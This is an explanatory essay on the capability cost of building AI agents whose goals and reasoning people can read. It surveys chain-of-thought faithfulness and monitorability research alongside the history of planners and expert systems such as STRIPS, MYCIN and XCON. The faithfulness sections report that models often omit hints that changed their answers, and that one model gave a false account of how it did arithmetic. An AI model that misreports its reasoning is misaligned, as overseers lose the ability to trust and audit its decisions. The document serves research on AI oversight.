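# The capability cost of building AI agents to be legible by design

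## What it means for an agent to be legible, and how the cost is measured

An AI agent is legible by design if it stores its goals, plans or reasons in a form that people can read, and acts on what it has stored. Researchers have built such agents since the late 1950s, at first as programs that worked through written lists of goals, and more recently by surrounding language models with ordinary software. When an agent does something harmful or odd, people need an audit trail to work out why, meaning a stored record from which an outsider can reconstruct what the agent did and its reasons. Most of today's strongest systems are trained in a way that does not by itself produce such a record. A legible design's capability tax is the capability it gives up compared with the best opaque design, and the size of the tax depends a good deal on how one measures it.

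### Agents, language models and written reasoning

An agent is a system that chooses an action in pursuit of a goal, observes the result and chooses again. A program that reads a bug report, edits some code, runs the tests and edits again is an agent. A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted until the network predicts text well. Its knowledge comes from training instead of being written in line by line, and nobody can read that knowledge by looking at the numbers. The model becomes an agent when a surrounding program, called the scaffold, passes its output to tools and feeds the results back in.

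In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task many times, a scoring rule rewards some of the attempts, and training makes whatever led to the reward more likely. Developers now use it to shape the chain of thought, the text that a language model writes for itself while working towards an answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes this training as a search for the chains of thought that best help the model reach a high-scoring answer. This is a reason to expect the text to contain the model's actual reasoning, though it may not contain all of it, since training rewards text that is useful to the model.

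### Readable parts, readable accounts and outside explanations

A program that reorders warehouse stock might keep a record with the line "if fewer than 20 filters remain, order 100", which it looks up and carries out every evening. An auditor who reads the line knows why an order went out, and a manager who changes the 20 to 30 changes when the program orders. A rough test of whether an agent is legible by design is therefore whether editing its record changes its behaviour to match.

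If a neural network replaces the rule, a language model can attach a paragraph of reasons to each order. That paragraph may well be easier to read than the rule was, but the manager can rewrite all of it and the same filters will still arrive. Showing that the paragraph gives the true reasons for the order requires separate evidence.

Engineers can also ignore a model's own account of its reasoning and trace which internal signals contributed to an output. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which such tracing exposed a false account. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, had to add 36 and 59. Researchers found features that do addition working alongside something like a lookup table, with entries such as "something near 36 plus something near 60". When they asked the model how it had found the sum, it described the schoolbook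 method of adding digit by digit and carrying, and didn't mention the lookup table.

Outside tools have their own weaknesses. Some now describe a network's internal states in words, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that one such tool is trained by scoring its text on how well the internal state can be reconstructed from it. A description can score well on that test without explaining anything.

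Chain of thought doesn't fit neatly into any of these descriptions. The model reads its own text as it writes, and the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) concludes that models use the text as external memory, retrieving intermediate results from it for later steps. To that extent, the text helps produce the answer. The same survey finds that models also work toward the answer in parallel, in ways the text doesn't show, so how much a given decision depended on the text has to be tested case by case.

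### Why a readable record can still mislead an auditor

A faithful record states the considerations that actually produced the action. Barez and colleagues list four requirements for such a record. Each written step should matter, so that replacing it with its opposite would affect the conclusion. The conclusion should depend on the steps. The record should name every factor that was critical to the outcome, though it need not list every internal computation. The reasoning should also be sound by the standards of its field. They apply this last requirement less strictly, because a model can faithfully record its own bad reasoning.

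Researchers usually test faithfulness by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". They keep the cases in which the model switches to B. The hint changed the model's answer in those cases, so a complete record should mention it. In one set of tests that Barez and colleagues cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Newer results are better but vary widely. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 models with public weights and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, with an average of 69.7%.

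Readability scores look quite different from scores on the hint tests. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade chains of thought for legibility (can a person follow the text?) and coverage (does it contain all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer?). DeepSeek-R1 scored 99% for legibility and 98% for coverage. The comparison with the hint tests is loose, because these were hard tasks that the model had answered correctly and for which it presumably needed the written working. But a chain of thought can contain an adequate argument for answer B and still omit that the professor's opinion tipped the choice. Emmons and colleagues do not claim to have measured faithfulness, which they regard as impossible to measure directly with present knowledge of what happens inside a model.

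Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests conflate omission with falsehood. A few sentences can't fully describe a computation spread across a whole network, but an incomplete description isn't necessarily false. They sampled the same questions repeatedly to see whether some of the chains would mention the hint. With the professor hint, one of their three small models mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts nearly 90% of the time, while the other two stayed below 50%. When the hint was in the formatting or in a pattern of black squares, extra attempts barely helped. So brevity is part of the problem, and more writing can fix that part. The distinction matters less to an auditor, since a loan file that omits the deciding factor is misleading even if every sentence in it is true.

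The auditor must also be able to see the record. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the private reasoning of open models with the answers they showed to users. In 55.4% of hint-influenced cases, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer did not, so anyone with only the answers would have missed it. Such limited access is close to normal for commercial models. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of vendors' controls, OpenAI gives its customers summaries instead of the raw chain of thought, and several of Anthropic's newer models omit the reasoning text by default.

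"Legibility" has a second meaning in this literature. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, use the word for solutions that a weaker checker can verify, however the model arrived at them. A mathematical proof can be legible in this sense without revealing how anyone found it. This kind of legibility is often enough for checking whether an answer is right, but it is of little use for explaining why an agent took an action such as emptying a bank account.

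### Four ways to measure the tax

The capability tax is related to the better-known alignment tax, which LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines as the extra cost of making sure a system is aligned, whether in developer time, computing or reduced performance. All three apply to legible designs, which also need a fourth measure.

The most direct comparison is to run the legible and non-legible designs on the same tasks with the same amount of compute, and measure how much performance is lost. Kirchner and colleagues' "legibility tax", the accuracy a model loses when trained to give checkable solutions, is a measure of this type.

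Another method is to hold performance equal and measure the extra compute. Jan Leike prefers this method in his 2022 essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* because it translates into money. If a model has to produce two answers and keep the better one to match its rival, the tax is 100%. OpenAI's "monitorability tax" is also measured in extra compute, in this case the amount needed to get the same capability from a model whose reasoning is easier to monitor.

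Human labour should be measured separately. Leike's rough guess was that developing InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, cost 5% to 20% as much as developing the underlying GPT-3, and that the effort would have been similar for a model ten times larger or smaller. A fixed cost like that becomes a smaller share of the total as models grow. But if people must write the agent's knowledge by hand, the labour grows with every subject the agent has to cover.

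The remaining measure is the range of tasks an agent can attempt, which averages hide. A planner that knows fifty kinds of action might solve every problem those actions can express but be unable to attempt any others. Comparing it with an opaque system only on problems both can attempt would then show no tax. Measurements on language models have a milder form of this weakness. OpenAI measured the trade-off on mathematics, science and coding, and warns that it may differ on less familiar tasks.

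### From a computing factor to a delay

In a hypothetical example, a readable design scores 80% on a set of tasks, an opaque design scores 84% with the same amount of computing, and the readable design needs three times as much computing to reach 84%.

The four-point loss and the threefold increase in computing are two measures of the same gap. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Anson Ho, February 2026) plots capability against computing, so a better method shifts the whole curve to the left. The vertical distance between two curves is the performance lost, and the horizontal distance is the extra computing needed to make up for it. The slope determines how one converts into the other. Tripling the computing amounts to about 1.6 doublings, so in the example each doubling adds roughly 2.5 points. If a doubling added only one point, closing the same four-point gap would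 take 16 times the computing. Near the top of a test, where curves flatten, a small loss in score can correspond to a very large increase in computing, and a design that has hit a ceiling can't close the gap with any amount of it.

A computing factor also converts into time, because the cost of any given capability keeps falling. Suppose it halves every 8 months. A design that needs m times the computing today needs m × 2^(−t/8) times today's opaque cost after t months. Setting that equal to 1 and solving for t gives

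delay in months = 8 × log2(m)

For m = 3, the lag is 12.7 months. A 10% overhead gives a lag of about one month, a factor of 10 gives 27 months, and a factor of 100 gives 53. The opaque design also becomes more efficient over the same period, so the readable one stays about 13 months behind for as long as the factor remains three.

The 8-month figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). Their paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated how fast the computing needed to train a model to a set level of performance fell between 2012 and 2023. Other estimates differ widely, partly because they track different things. Ho (2026) guesses that the computing needed for training falls tenfold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the price of running a model to reach a given benchmark score fell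 thirteenfold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, adjusted posted prices for the quality of the models on sale and found a much slower decline.

| Estimate | What gets cheaper | Rate | Delay for a factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Training to a given level | Halves every 8 months (range 5 to 14) | 13 months (8 to 22) |
| Epoch AI | Training to a given level | 10× a year (range 2× to 50×) | 6 months (3 to 19) |
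| Roodman and Bye | Running a model to a given benchmark score | 13× a year | 5 months |
| Zhu | Posted price at constant quality | About 2.1× a year | 18 months |
| Zhu | Price per completed task | No fall | No end |

For the bottom row, Zhu found that the amount of text reasoning models used per task rose faster than the price of text fell, so buyers paid no less for finished work. On that measure, a readable design that costs three times as much as an opaque one stays three times as expensive and never becomes as cheap as the opaque one is now.

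The formula also assumes that progress is steady and that it reaches both designs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the efficiency gains it measured to a single change of network architecture, so any fixed halving time is an average over long periods of little progress and occasional large gains. A design that cannot adopt the next major advance falls further behind, and a set of handwritten rules gains nothing from better training data.

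### Prohibitive for whom

A threefold increase in cost can be trivial for a single user. By Roodman and Bye's figures, a model that gets 75% on a hard science exam cost about 30 cents a question in early 2025, and less than 18 months later the price was 0.04 cents. Tripling that would still be noticeable for an agent that works all day. The user could instead keep to the original budget and accept the 80%, which means 20 failures in a hundred where the opaque design has 16. If reading the record lets the user catch half of those 20, and all of the opaque design's failures go unnoticed, the legible design does less damage, but only if the record is faithful.

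A firm with rivals has much less room. Leike thought that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market because customers can easily switch suppliers, though 10% is only about a month on the 8-month clock. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes competition on performance, cost and date. A supplier of routine document processing competes largely on cost, and a tripled computing bill could put it out of business. A laboratory racing to be first would care more about the 13-month delay. In September 2026 the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic scored 166 and 164 on the capability index in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. With rivals that close, a firm that fell a year behind would probably lose its place at the front. The tax can also be negative. People testing InstructGPT preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter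 GPT-3 because it was easier to use. A buyer who has to justify decisions to a court might value a reliable audit trail in the same way.

If a regulator requires every supplier in a market to meet the same standard of legibility, none of them loses customers there to a less legible rival. The public then bears the tax, through more expensive services or capabilities that arrive a year late. Suppliers outside the regulator's reach remain a problem. Some uses can tolerate a tax far above a factor of three. Leike gives the example of AI that does safety research. If that work costs 1% of a new model's development budget, a tax of 1,000% raises it only to 11%. For a rule limited to lending decisions, for example, the range of tasks the system can handle may matter most and the computing bill least, because a readable system that cannot handle one applicant in ten leaves those people waiting for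 a human or for the opaque system the rule was meant to replace.

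## Goal stacks in the first planning programs, 1957 to 1990

The first agents that people could read were programs that proved theorems, solved puzzles and, later, pushed boxes around a laboratory. Each kept an explicit list of goals and chose its next action based on its current goal, so anyone with a printout could see what the program was doing and why. The programs were narrow and sometimes clumsy, and theorists later proved that this kind of planning is extremely hard in general. Legibility caused fewer of these problems than it might seem.

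### Means-ends analysis in the General Problem Solver

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon developed the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957, partly to study how people solve problems. GPS used means-ends analysis. It compared the current state with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked for an operator that would reduce it. Each operator described an action, the conditions it required and the changes it made. If the chosen operator's conditions did not yet hold, GPS made meeting them a subgoal and repeated the comparison for that subgoal.

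Newell (1963), in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, uses the example of a logic problem in which "R and (if not P then Q)" must be turned into "(Q or P) and R". The two halves are in the wrong order, so one solution starts with a rule that swaps the sides of an "and". The left half still has an "if" where the target has an "or", so the next step is a rule that rewrites "if not P then Q" as "P or Q". Swapping P and Q then gives the target.

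GPS worked on one goal at a time, and a network linked each goal to the larger goal it served. Someone who stopped the program could look up the current goal and follow the links upward to find out why it was there. Storing each goal took 100 to 150 words of computer memory, which was scarce in 1963. The working space was about 16,000 words, enough for at most 160 goals.

Memory soon became cheap, but someone still had to write a "task environment" for each subject before GPS could work on it. Newell's instructions for adding one run to about twenty items, including a table of which operators reduce which differences. The version he describes had two finished environments, one for logic and one for the puzzle of ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. Nested goals returned in the 1980s in Soar, which Newell helped design.

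### STRIPS, step by step

Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built STRIPS at the Stanford Research Institute, where it planned for a mobile robot. As Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, explain, the program describes the world as a collection of logical formulas, such as "the robot is in room 1". Each operator has preconditions, which must be true before the action, a delete list of facts that the action makes false, and an add list of facts that it makes true. Anything on neither list stays as it was. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, illustrate the format with two operators:

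| Operator | Preconditions | Delete list | Add list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go through a door from room x to room y | Robot in x; the door connects x and y | Robot's old location | Robot in y |
| Push a box through a door from room x to room y | Robot and box in x; the door connects x and y | Old locations of robot and box | Robot and box in y |

The program's goals form a goal stack, a last-in, first-out list like a pile of plates. STRIPS works on the top goal, pushes any subgoals above it, and pops a goal off once it is true. The loop has four steps:

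1. Check whether the top goal is true in the current description. If it is, go to step 4.
2. Otherwise, find an operator whose add list would supply what is missing.
3. Push that operator's preconditions onto the stack as a new goal, and return to step 1.
4. Pop the goal. If it was the main goal, stop. If not, apply the operator whose preconditions have just come true, update the description, and return to step 1.

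Suppose the robot is in room 1, a box is in room 2 next door, and the goal is to have a box in room 1. The goal is false, but pushing the box through the door would make it true. Pushing requires the robot and the box to be in the same room, so getting them into the same room becomes the top goal. The robot can do this by going through the door to room 2, and the preconditions for that already hold. STRIPS applies that operator to its description of the rooms and pops the subgoal. It then applies the push to the description, finds that the main goal is true, and stops with a two-step plan before the robot has moved.

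An observer who paused the program halfway would find the predicted state of the world, the goals still outstanding and the operator waiting for each. The next entry down the stack would show that the robot was going to room 2 because it has to be there to push the box. Editing the record also changes the behaviour, since the program would have no plan if the fact that a door joins the rooms were removed. But several operators will often serve the same goal, and STRIPS searches the alternatives as a tree. A single stack is one branch of that tree and does not record why the program tried this branch before the others.

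Things went wrong when the robot moved, so a supervising program called PLANEX had to determine whether the steps so far had succeeded and which ones still needed doing. A list of actions wasn't enough for this, so Fikes and colleagues stored each plan in a "triangle table", which lists the facts that each step makes true and marks the ones that later steps depend on. For the box plan, the table marks "robot in room 2" as a fact that the first step makes true and the push depends on. PLANEX can resume at any point in a plan if the marked facts for the remaining steps already hold.

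In one imaginary example, a robot tries to push a box under a window so that it can climb up and close the window, which the real robot couldn't do. It finds another box already there, and PLANEX recognises that this box will do and carries on. The tables also let STRIPS reuse parts of old plans as single steps in new ones, which cut planning time and made longer plans feasible. In this case legibility made the robot more capable, because the robot needed the record of what each step was for to recover and to learn.

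The format has lasted. It shaped PDDL, the planning language used by many later planners, including some that researchers now attach to language models.

### The Sussman anomaly

STRIPS worked on one goal at a time, under the default assumption that achieving one would not disturb another. This assumption fails even in a problem with three blocks, known as the Sussman anomaly after Gerald Sussman, who discussed it in his 1973 thesis. Chapman (1985), in *Planning for Conjunctive Goals*, credits the problem to Allen Brown.

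Block C sits on block A, and B stands by itself. The goals are A on B and B on C, which together make a tower with A at the top. Tate's *Interacting Goals and Their Use* allows two actions: clearing a block by taking off whatever is on it, and putting one clear block on another. The table shows the goal stack at each step, with the newest goal first. "Both" stands for the main goal, that A is on B and B is on C at the same time.

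| Blocks now | Goal stack, newest first | What STRIPS does |
|---|---|---|
| C on A; B alone | A on B / B on C / both | Chooses "put A on B". A isn't clear, so it pushes that as a goal |
| C on A; B alone | A clear / A on B / B on C / both | **Move 1:** clears A, and C goes to the table |
| All on the table | A on B / B on C / both | **Move 2:** puts A on B |
| A on B; C alone | B on C / both | Chooses "put B on C". B isn't clear, so it pushes that as a goal |
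| A on B; C alone | B clear / B on C / both | **Move 3:** clears B, which undoes "A on B" |
| All on the table | B on C / both | **Move 4:** puts B on C |
| B on C; A alone | both | Finds that "A on B" is false and pushes it again |
| B on C; A alone | A on B / both | **Move 5:** puts A on B |
| A on B on C | both | Finds the main goal true and stops |

Three moves would have been enough: clear A, put B on C, and put A on B. But STRIPS removes "A on B" from the stack after move 2, and nothing left on the stack marks it as a fact to preserve. Move 3 undoes it, and STRIPS detects this only when it returns to the main goal. Taking the goals in the other order is worse. STRIPS puts B on C while C is still on A, so it has to take both off before it can move A, and the plan grows to six steps.

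The stack in the table accurately records the reason for every move, and a reader can point to the exact line where the plan goes wrong, but the plan is still 67% longer than it needs to be. Interactions between goals could also have worse effects than extra moves. In Keys and Boxes, a puzzle Tate had been working on, they would stop a program like STRIPS from finding any plan at all. Blocks can always be put back where they were, but some actions are harder to reverse.

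### Repairing the stack

Sussman's own program, HACKER, wrote a quick plan on optimistic assumptions and then debugged it. It kept a list of the goals it had achieved and checked for any step that would undo one. An observer could therefore see what remained to be done and also what had to stay true, which the stack described above did not show. HACKER also had names for its bugs. "Prerequisite Clobbers Brother Goal", for instance, meant that preparing for one goal had undone another, and the usual patch was to reverse the order of the two goals.

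On the three blocks, either order of the goals causes a violation. According to Tate, HACKER then allows the violation and produces the same plan as STRIPS. Chapman explains that Sussman had a way to get the three-move plan, by moving one step on its own, but regarded it as a "hack". HACKER wrote its plans as computer programs, with a subroutine for each goal, and moving the step would have taken it out of its subroutine.

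Here a readable format does reduce performance. A plan with one subroutine per goal reads like an outline, with each step listed under the goal it serves. In the three-move plan, clearing A serves the goal "A on B", but B has to move onto C before A can move, so the steps for "A on B" come before and after a step for the other goal. An outline with a single heading per goal can't hold the steps in that order, and keeping the outline adds two moves. A planner can avoid the extra moves without being opaque, because a triangle table can record what each step is for wherever it falls in the plan.

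Tate's INTERPLAN started with the same optimistic assumption and used each violation to decide what to try next. If preparing for one goal undid another, the program first tried the goals in reverse order. If that also failed, it moved the precondition that caused the violation ahead of the goal it had undone. In the log Tate printed for the three blocks, the program tries A on B first and hits a violation when it clears B. It starts again with B on C and hits another when it clears A. It then moves "A clear" to the front and finds the three-move plan, all in 2.1 seconds of computer time. The log is about twenty lines long and includes both abandoned attempts, each ending with a note of the violation and the remedy. Readers can see from it why the program rejected the obvious plans, which they could not learn from a STRIPS stack alone.

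Earl Sacerdoti's NOAH (1975) dropped the assumption that a planner must put its steps in order as it goes. In partial-order planning, a plan is a set of steps together with only those ordering constraints that the planner has found a reason for. David Chapman later wrote a planner called TWEAK to put the method on a firm mathematical footing. On the three blocks, TWEAK begins with "put A on B" and "put B on C" in no particular order. Putting A on B would cover B, which must be clear to move, so B has to go onto C first. A needs to be clear as well, which calls for a step that moves C to the table before A moves. That step must also come before B lands on C and pins it down. These constraints leave only one possible order, and it is the three-move plan. (Chapman's walk-through assumes that the program guesses right at every choice. In general it has to search.)

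Every constraint in a partial-order plan has a reason behind it, so the plan shows which parts of the order matter and which are arbitrary. But the reader can no longer see the state of the world at each step, as they could with the stack. What is true when a given step begins depends on which other steps have already happened, and ten unordered steps can run in 3,628,800 different orders. Chapman found a rule that lets a program decide fairly quickly whether a fact is certain to hold at a given point. Roughly, some earlier step must establish the fact, and for any step that might undo it there must be another that restores it in time. Few people could apply this rule to a long plan by eye.

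NOAH was much harder to understand than its plans. Chapman set out to copy it exactly. After reading Sacerdoti's description four times and making three misconceived attempts, he had "a planner that worked, but no idea why". People can inspect such an agent's goals and steps without understanding the search that produced them, but an auditor who wants to know why it missed a better plan may need to understand the search as well.

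### The complexity results

Chapman proved that TWEAK's plans are always correct and that it finds a plan whenever one exists. He also proved that planning in TWEAK's language is undecidable, which means no program can finish with the right answer on every problem in the language. His proof turns any computer program into a planning problem that has a solution only if the program halts, and no general method can tell whether a program halts.

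The theorem is weaker than it sounds, as Chapman himself pointed out. It relies on an infinitely long description of the starting situation, and the difficulty comes from plans that can be arbitrarily long. The planner in the proof never has to backtrack from a wrong choice. Chapman's second version has a finite starting description, but it needs actions whose effects depend on the situation, which neither STRIPS nor TWEAK allows.

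Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, studied a finite version of the problem. Propositional STRIPS has no variables, so every fact and every action must be listed separately. The three blocks need 12 facts and 18 operators, and 100 blocks would need 10,100 facts and 990,000 operators. Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows only as a polynomial (such as the square or the cube) of the size of the problem. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any other problem in the class.

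Planning can be done with little memory. If a problem has n facts, each true or false, there are 2^n possible states. A plan never needs to visit the same state twice, so the shortest one has fewer than 2^n steps. To find out whether N steps are enough to get from one state to another, a program can try every possible halfway state, checking whether N/2 steps lead there and N/2 more lead to the end. It splits each half in the same way until it reaches single steps. At any moment it has to remember about one halfway state for each level of splitting, and there are only about n levels. With 100 facts, that is 100 states of 100 bits each, a little over a kilobyte. But the program would take far too long to run, because there are 2^100 (about 10^30) halfway states to try at every level.

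Bylander showed that planning is as hard as any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with limited memory. The proof translates the computations of a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, into planning problems. Each possible move of the machine becomes three operators, and the goal is for the machine to accept its input. A plan exists exactly when the machine accepts, so a fast method for planning would give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE. This remains true even if each operator has at most two preconditions and two effects.

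Much of the difficulty comes from actions that undo things, as it did with the blocks. If operators can only make facts true, the shortest plan can't have more steps than there are facts. The problem is then NP-complete, which is still hard but thought to be easier, because a program can check a proposed solution quickly. Later researchers found that operators with two preconditions and one effect are enough to make planning PSPACE-complete. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*, examine operators with one precondition and one effect, for which the exact difficulty is still unknown. They established by computer that with six facts, and therefore 64 states, the longest plan ever needed has 39 steps. The calculation took about two weeks on one processor core.

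### Whether the difficulty comes from legibility

Bylander's theorem is about the planning problem itself, so it applies to every program that solves it. He notes that the result holds for any type of planner, and that it would still hold if a black box returned the next state for each action in place of written operators. A neural network that always found a plan when there was one would face the same barrier as STRIPS. Bylander assumed, as most theorists do, that PSPACE-complete problems have no fast general solution, though he noted in 1994 that nobody had proved it. If he was right, no system can solve all of these planning problems quickly, whether or not people can read it. Some of the problems also have no short plan. A record of 2^40 steps would be useless to an auditor, but an opaque agent would also have to carry out all of those steps.

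Readable and opaque systems can also avoid this difficulty in the same ways, by producing plans that aren't the shortest or by sometimes failing to find one. Finding the shortest plan for a large set of blocks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. Finding some plan is easy, because a program can take every tower apart and then build the new ones from the table up. That rule fits in one readable sentence, and on the three blocks it happens to give the three-move plan that STRIPS did not find.

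The theorems cover only the worst case, so they don't show whether a trained network would guess better than a readable planner on the problems people actually have. Bylander cites other work of his in which most problems were easy, under certain assumptions about how they arise. Any advantage of opaque systems here would have to be found by measuring performance on real tasks.

Another of Chapman's theorems bears more directly on legibility, because it concerns reading an existing plan. An action's effects can depend on the situation, as when a switch turns a light on only if the power is connected. Chapman proved that when a partly ordered plan contains such actions, working out whether a fact is certain to be true at the end is NP-hard. In his proof, each of many steps can fall before or after a checkpoint, and every arrangement corresponds to a different row of a truth table, so 30 such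 steps give about a billion cases. A flexible plan is therefore harder to approve in advance than to audit afterward, when an auditor can ask for the order the agent actually followed and work through the steps one by one.

The readable operators in these planners limited the range of problems they could handle. Chapman wrote that the restrictions on describing actions made TWEAK "almost useless as a real-world planner". Each action's description must list every change the action causes, and those changes must be the same each time. TWEAK therefore cannot infer that when a robot carries a block to the next room, any block on top of it moves too. It also cannot represent a block with room for two others on top, because the space left after adding one depends on how much there was before. Richer descriptions would cover such cases but make the reasoning much slower, and Chapman suspected that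 the slowdown would be serious in practice. An agent that learns by trial and error can carry the lower block to the next room without anyone having described what happens to the upper one.

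## Expert systems, Cyc and the cost of writing knowledge by hand, 1975 to 2025

The early planners used a handful of written operators and could do little outside puzzles and prepared rooms. Other researchers tried writing down far more by interviewing doctors, chemists and engineers about one narrow job at a time and turning the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. Stefik (1982) explains that people call these expert systems "knowledge based" because their performance depends critically on the facts and rules of thumb that experts use. Some of these systems matched specialists, and people could read every rule. The main burden was human labour, which kept growing after the systems were in use.

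### How MYCIN ran and explained itself

Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on blood infections and meningitis. Its knowledge consisted of several hundred production rules, which fire when their conditions match what the program holds in memory. One rule is roughly: if the patient has a primary bloodstream infection, the culture came from a normally sterile site, and the organism probably entered through the gut, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7 on a scale up to 1) that the organism is *Bacteroides*.

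MYCIN worked backward from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that could identify one and checked their conditions. Any condition it couldn't yet settle became a subgoal with rules of its own. If no rule could settle it, the program prompted the doctor for the answer. The chain of unfinished goals worked much like the goal stack in STRIPS.

When MYCIN asks where the organism entered the body, the doctor can type WHY instead of answering. MYCIN then prints the rule above, lists the two conditions it has already established, and shows that meeting the third would point to *Bacteroides*. Typing WHY again shows the higher-level goal that the rule serves. HOW works in the other direction, printing the rules behind a conclusion, and the doctor can ask HOW again about each of their conditions. These explanations come from the same rules and goals that drive the program, so they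 faithfully record what it has done.

MYCIN's readable format didn't make its advice worse. In a 1979 study by Victor Yu and colleagues, eight specialists judged treatments for ten meningitis cases without knowing who had chosen them. MYCIN's choices received an acceptability rating of 65%, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of Stanford's medical faculty.

But MYCIN could explain its advice only by citing its rules. William Clancey, who tried to use those rules to teach medical students, discussed one that advises against giving tetracycline to children under eight. The reason is that the drug stains growing teeth, but the rule works without that fact, so nobody had entered it and a user who typed WHY could not retrieve it. An auditor could learn which rule had produced a recommendation without learning whether the rule was a good one.

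### Feigenbaum's bottleneck

Edward Feigenbaum, who led much of the Stanford work, argued in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977) that the power of such programs came mostly from their specific knowledge, and much less from their method of reasoning. If so, progress depended on the supply of knowledge. In *Knowledge Engineering* (1980) he described how computer scientists worked with individual experts to draw out their rules of thumb. He found this slow, tedious and expensive, and called knowledge acquisition "the critical bottleneck problem in artificial intelligence".

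Feigenbaum was writing about getting knowledge into a program, but the best-documented commercial expert system showed that keeping that knowledge correct could take at least as much work.

### Configuring computers with R1/XCON

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose the parts of their computers, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. A typical order for its VAX-11/780 had about 90 components, out of some 420 that DEC supported. Someone had to work out what was missing from the order and where every board, cabinet and cable should go. DEC had failed several times to automate this with conventional programs. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University then wrote R1, which DEC called XCON.

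R1 worked forward from the order. As McDermott explains in *R1*, the program's working memory held descriptions of the components, the partly finished layout and a marker for the current subtask. On each cycle, the program found every rule whose conditions matched this memory, picked one and carried out its actions. That changed the memory, so different rules matched on the next cycle. One rule, shortened, attaches a dual-port disk drive to two controllers if the drive is unassigned and both controllers are empty. R1 usually had enough knowledge at each step to choose correctly without backtracking. An average order took 1,056 rule firings and about two and a half minutes of computer time.

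McDermott's first version of R1 had about 250 rules and took three person-months to write. It could configure simple orders, and he guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed, but the number of rules tripled over the next five months. McDermott explains in *The Formative Years* that the experts couldn't just list what they knew. They looked at R1's output, spotted a mistake and described what should have happened, which reminded them of related cases. For two subtasks they insisted that they had told him everything, so he wrote those parts as fixed procedures. They were wrong, and his team later had to replace the procedures with rules.

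McDermott's counts, together with those in Polit's *R1 And Beyond* and Soloway, Bachant and Jensen's *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987), show how the system grew.

| Date | Rules (about) | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Demonstration on simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Version that DEC tested and began using in January 1980 |
| Mid-1980 | 500 | McDermott's team had rewritten it and cut redundant rules |
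| December 1980 | 850 | New abilities and corrections |
| About 1981 | 1,000 | DEC's own staff took over maintenance |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | Handled all VAX-11 computers made in the United States |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules changed every year |

In late 1979 six experts checked R1's work on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, ten of them in details finer than human configurers normally worked out. In regular use between May and December 1980, DEC's factories filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The causes fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong rules, missing rules, wrong component descriptions, errors in the data typed in, and false alarms. Only the first three were faults in R1's knowledge, which suggests that it got roughly 24% of orders wrong. People at DEC had expected it to get at least 90% right.

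According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95% to 98% accuracy and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year.

Changing half of 6,200 rules a year means 3,100 changes, or about 12 a day over 250 working days. McDermott had written his first 250 rules at about four a day, so at that pace three people would have to work full time just to write the changes. DEC could easily afford this, since it saved about $8,000 for every rule it changed, although Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Computing time was a smaller problem. It rose to about 15 minutes an order when R1 moved to a slower machine, but timing studies suggested that a faster version of the rule interpreter would cut it to a minute and a half.

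XCON therefore lost no obvious capability by being legible, since no opaque program of its day could do the same job. But few expert systems entered operation as XCON did. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) describes a rule-based NASA program that turned astronomers' observing requests into the details needed for scheduling the telescope, and calls it one of a very few rule-based expert systems that had ever entered operation.

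### Why readable rules did not make XCON predictable

Soloway and colleagues reported that by 1987 XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming increasingly difficult to change. The difficulty was in working out what the rules would do together, although the rules themselves were no harder to read than before.

Rules in R1 did not call each other. On every cycle, the interpreter compared every rule with memory. If several rules matched, it usually chose one that matched everything another did and more, on the assumption that this rule covered a special case. This made R1 easy to extend, because a programmer could add an exception without changing the general rule. It also meant that a new rule could silently take over from an old one.

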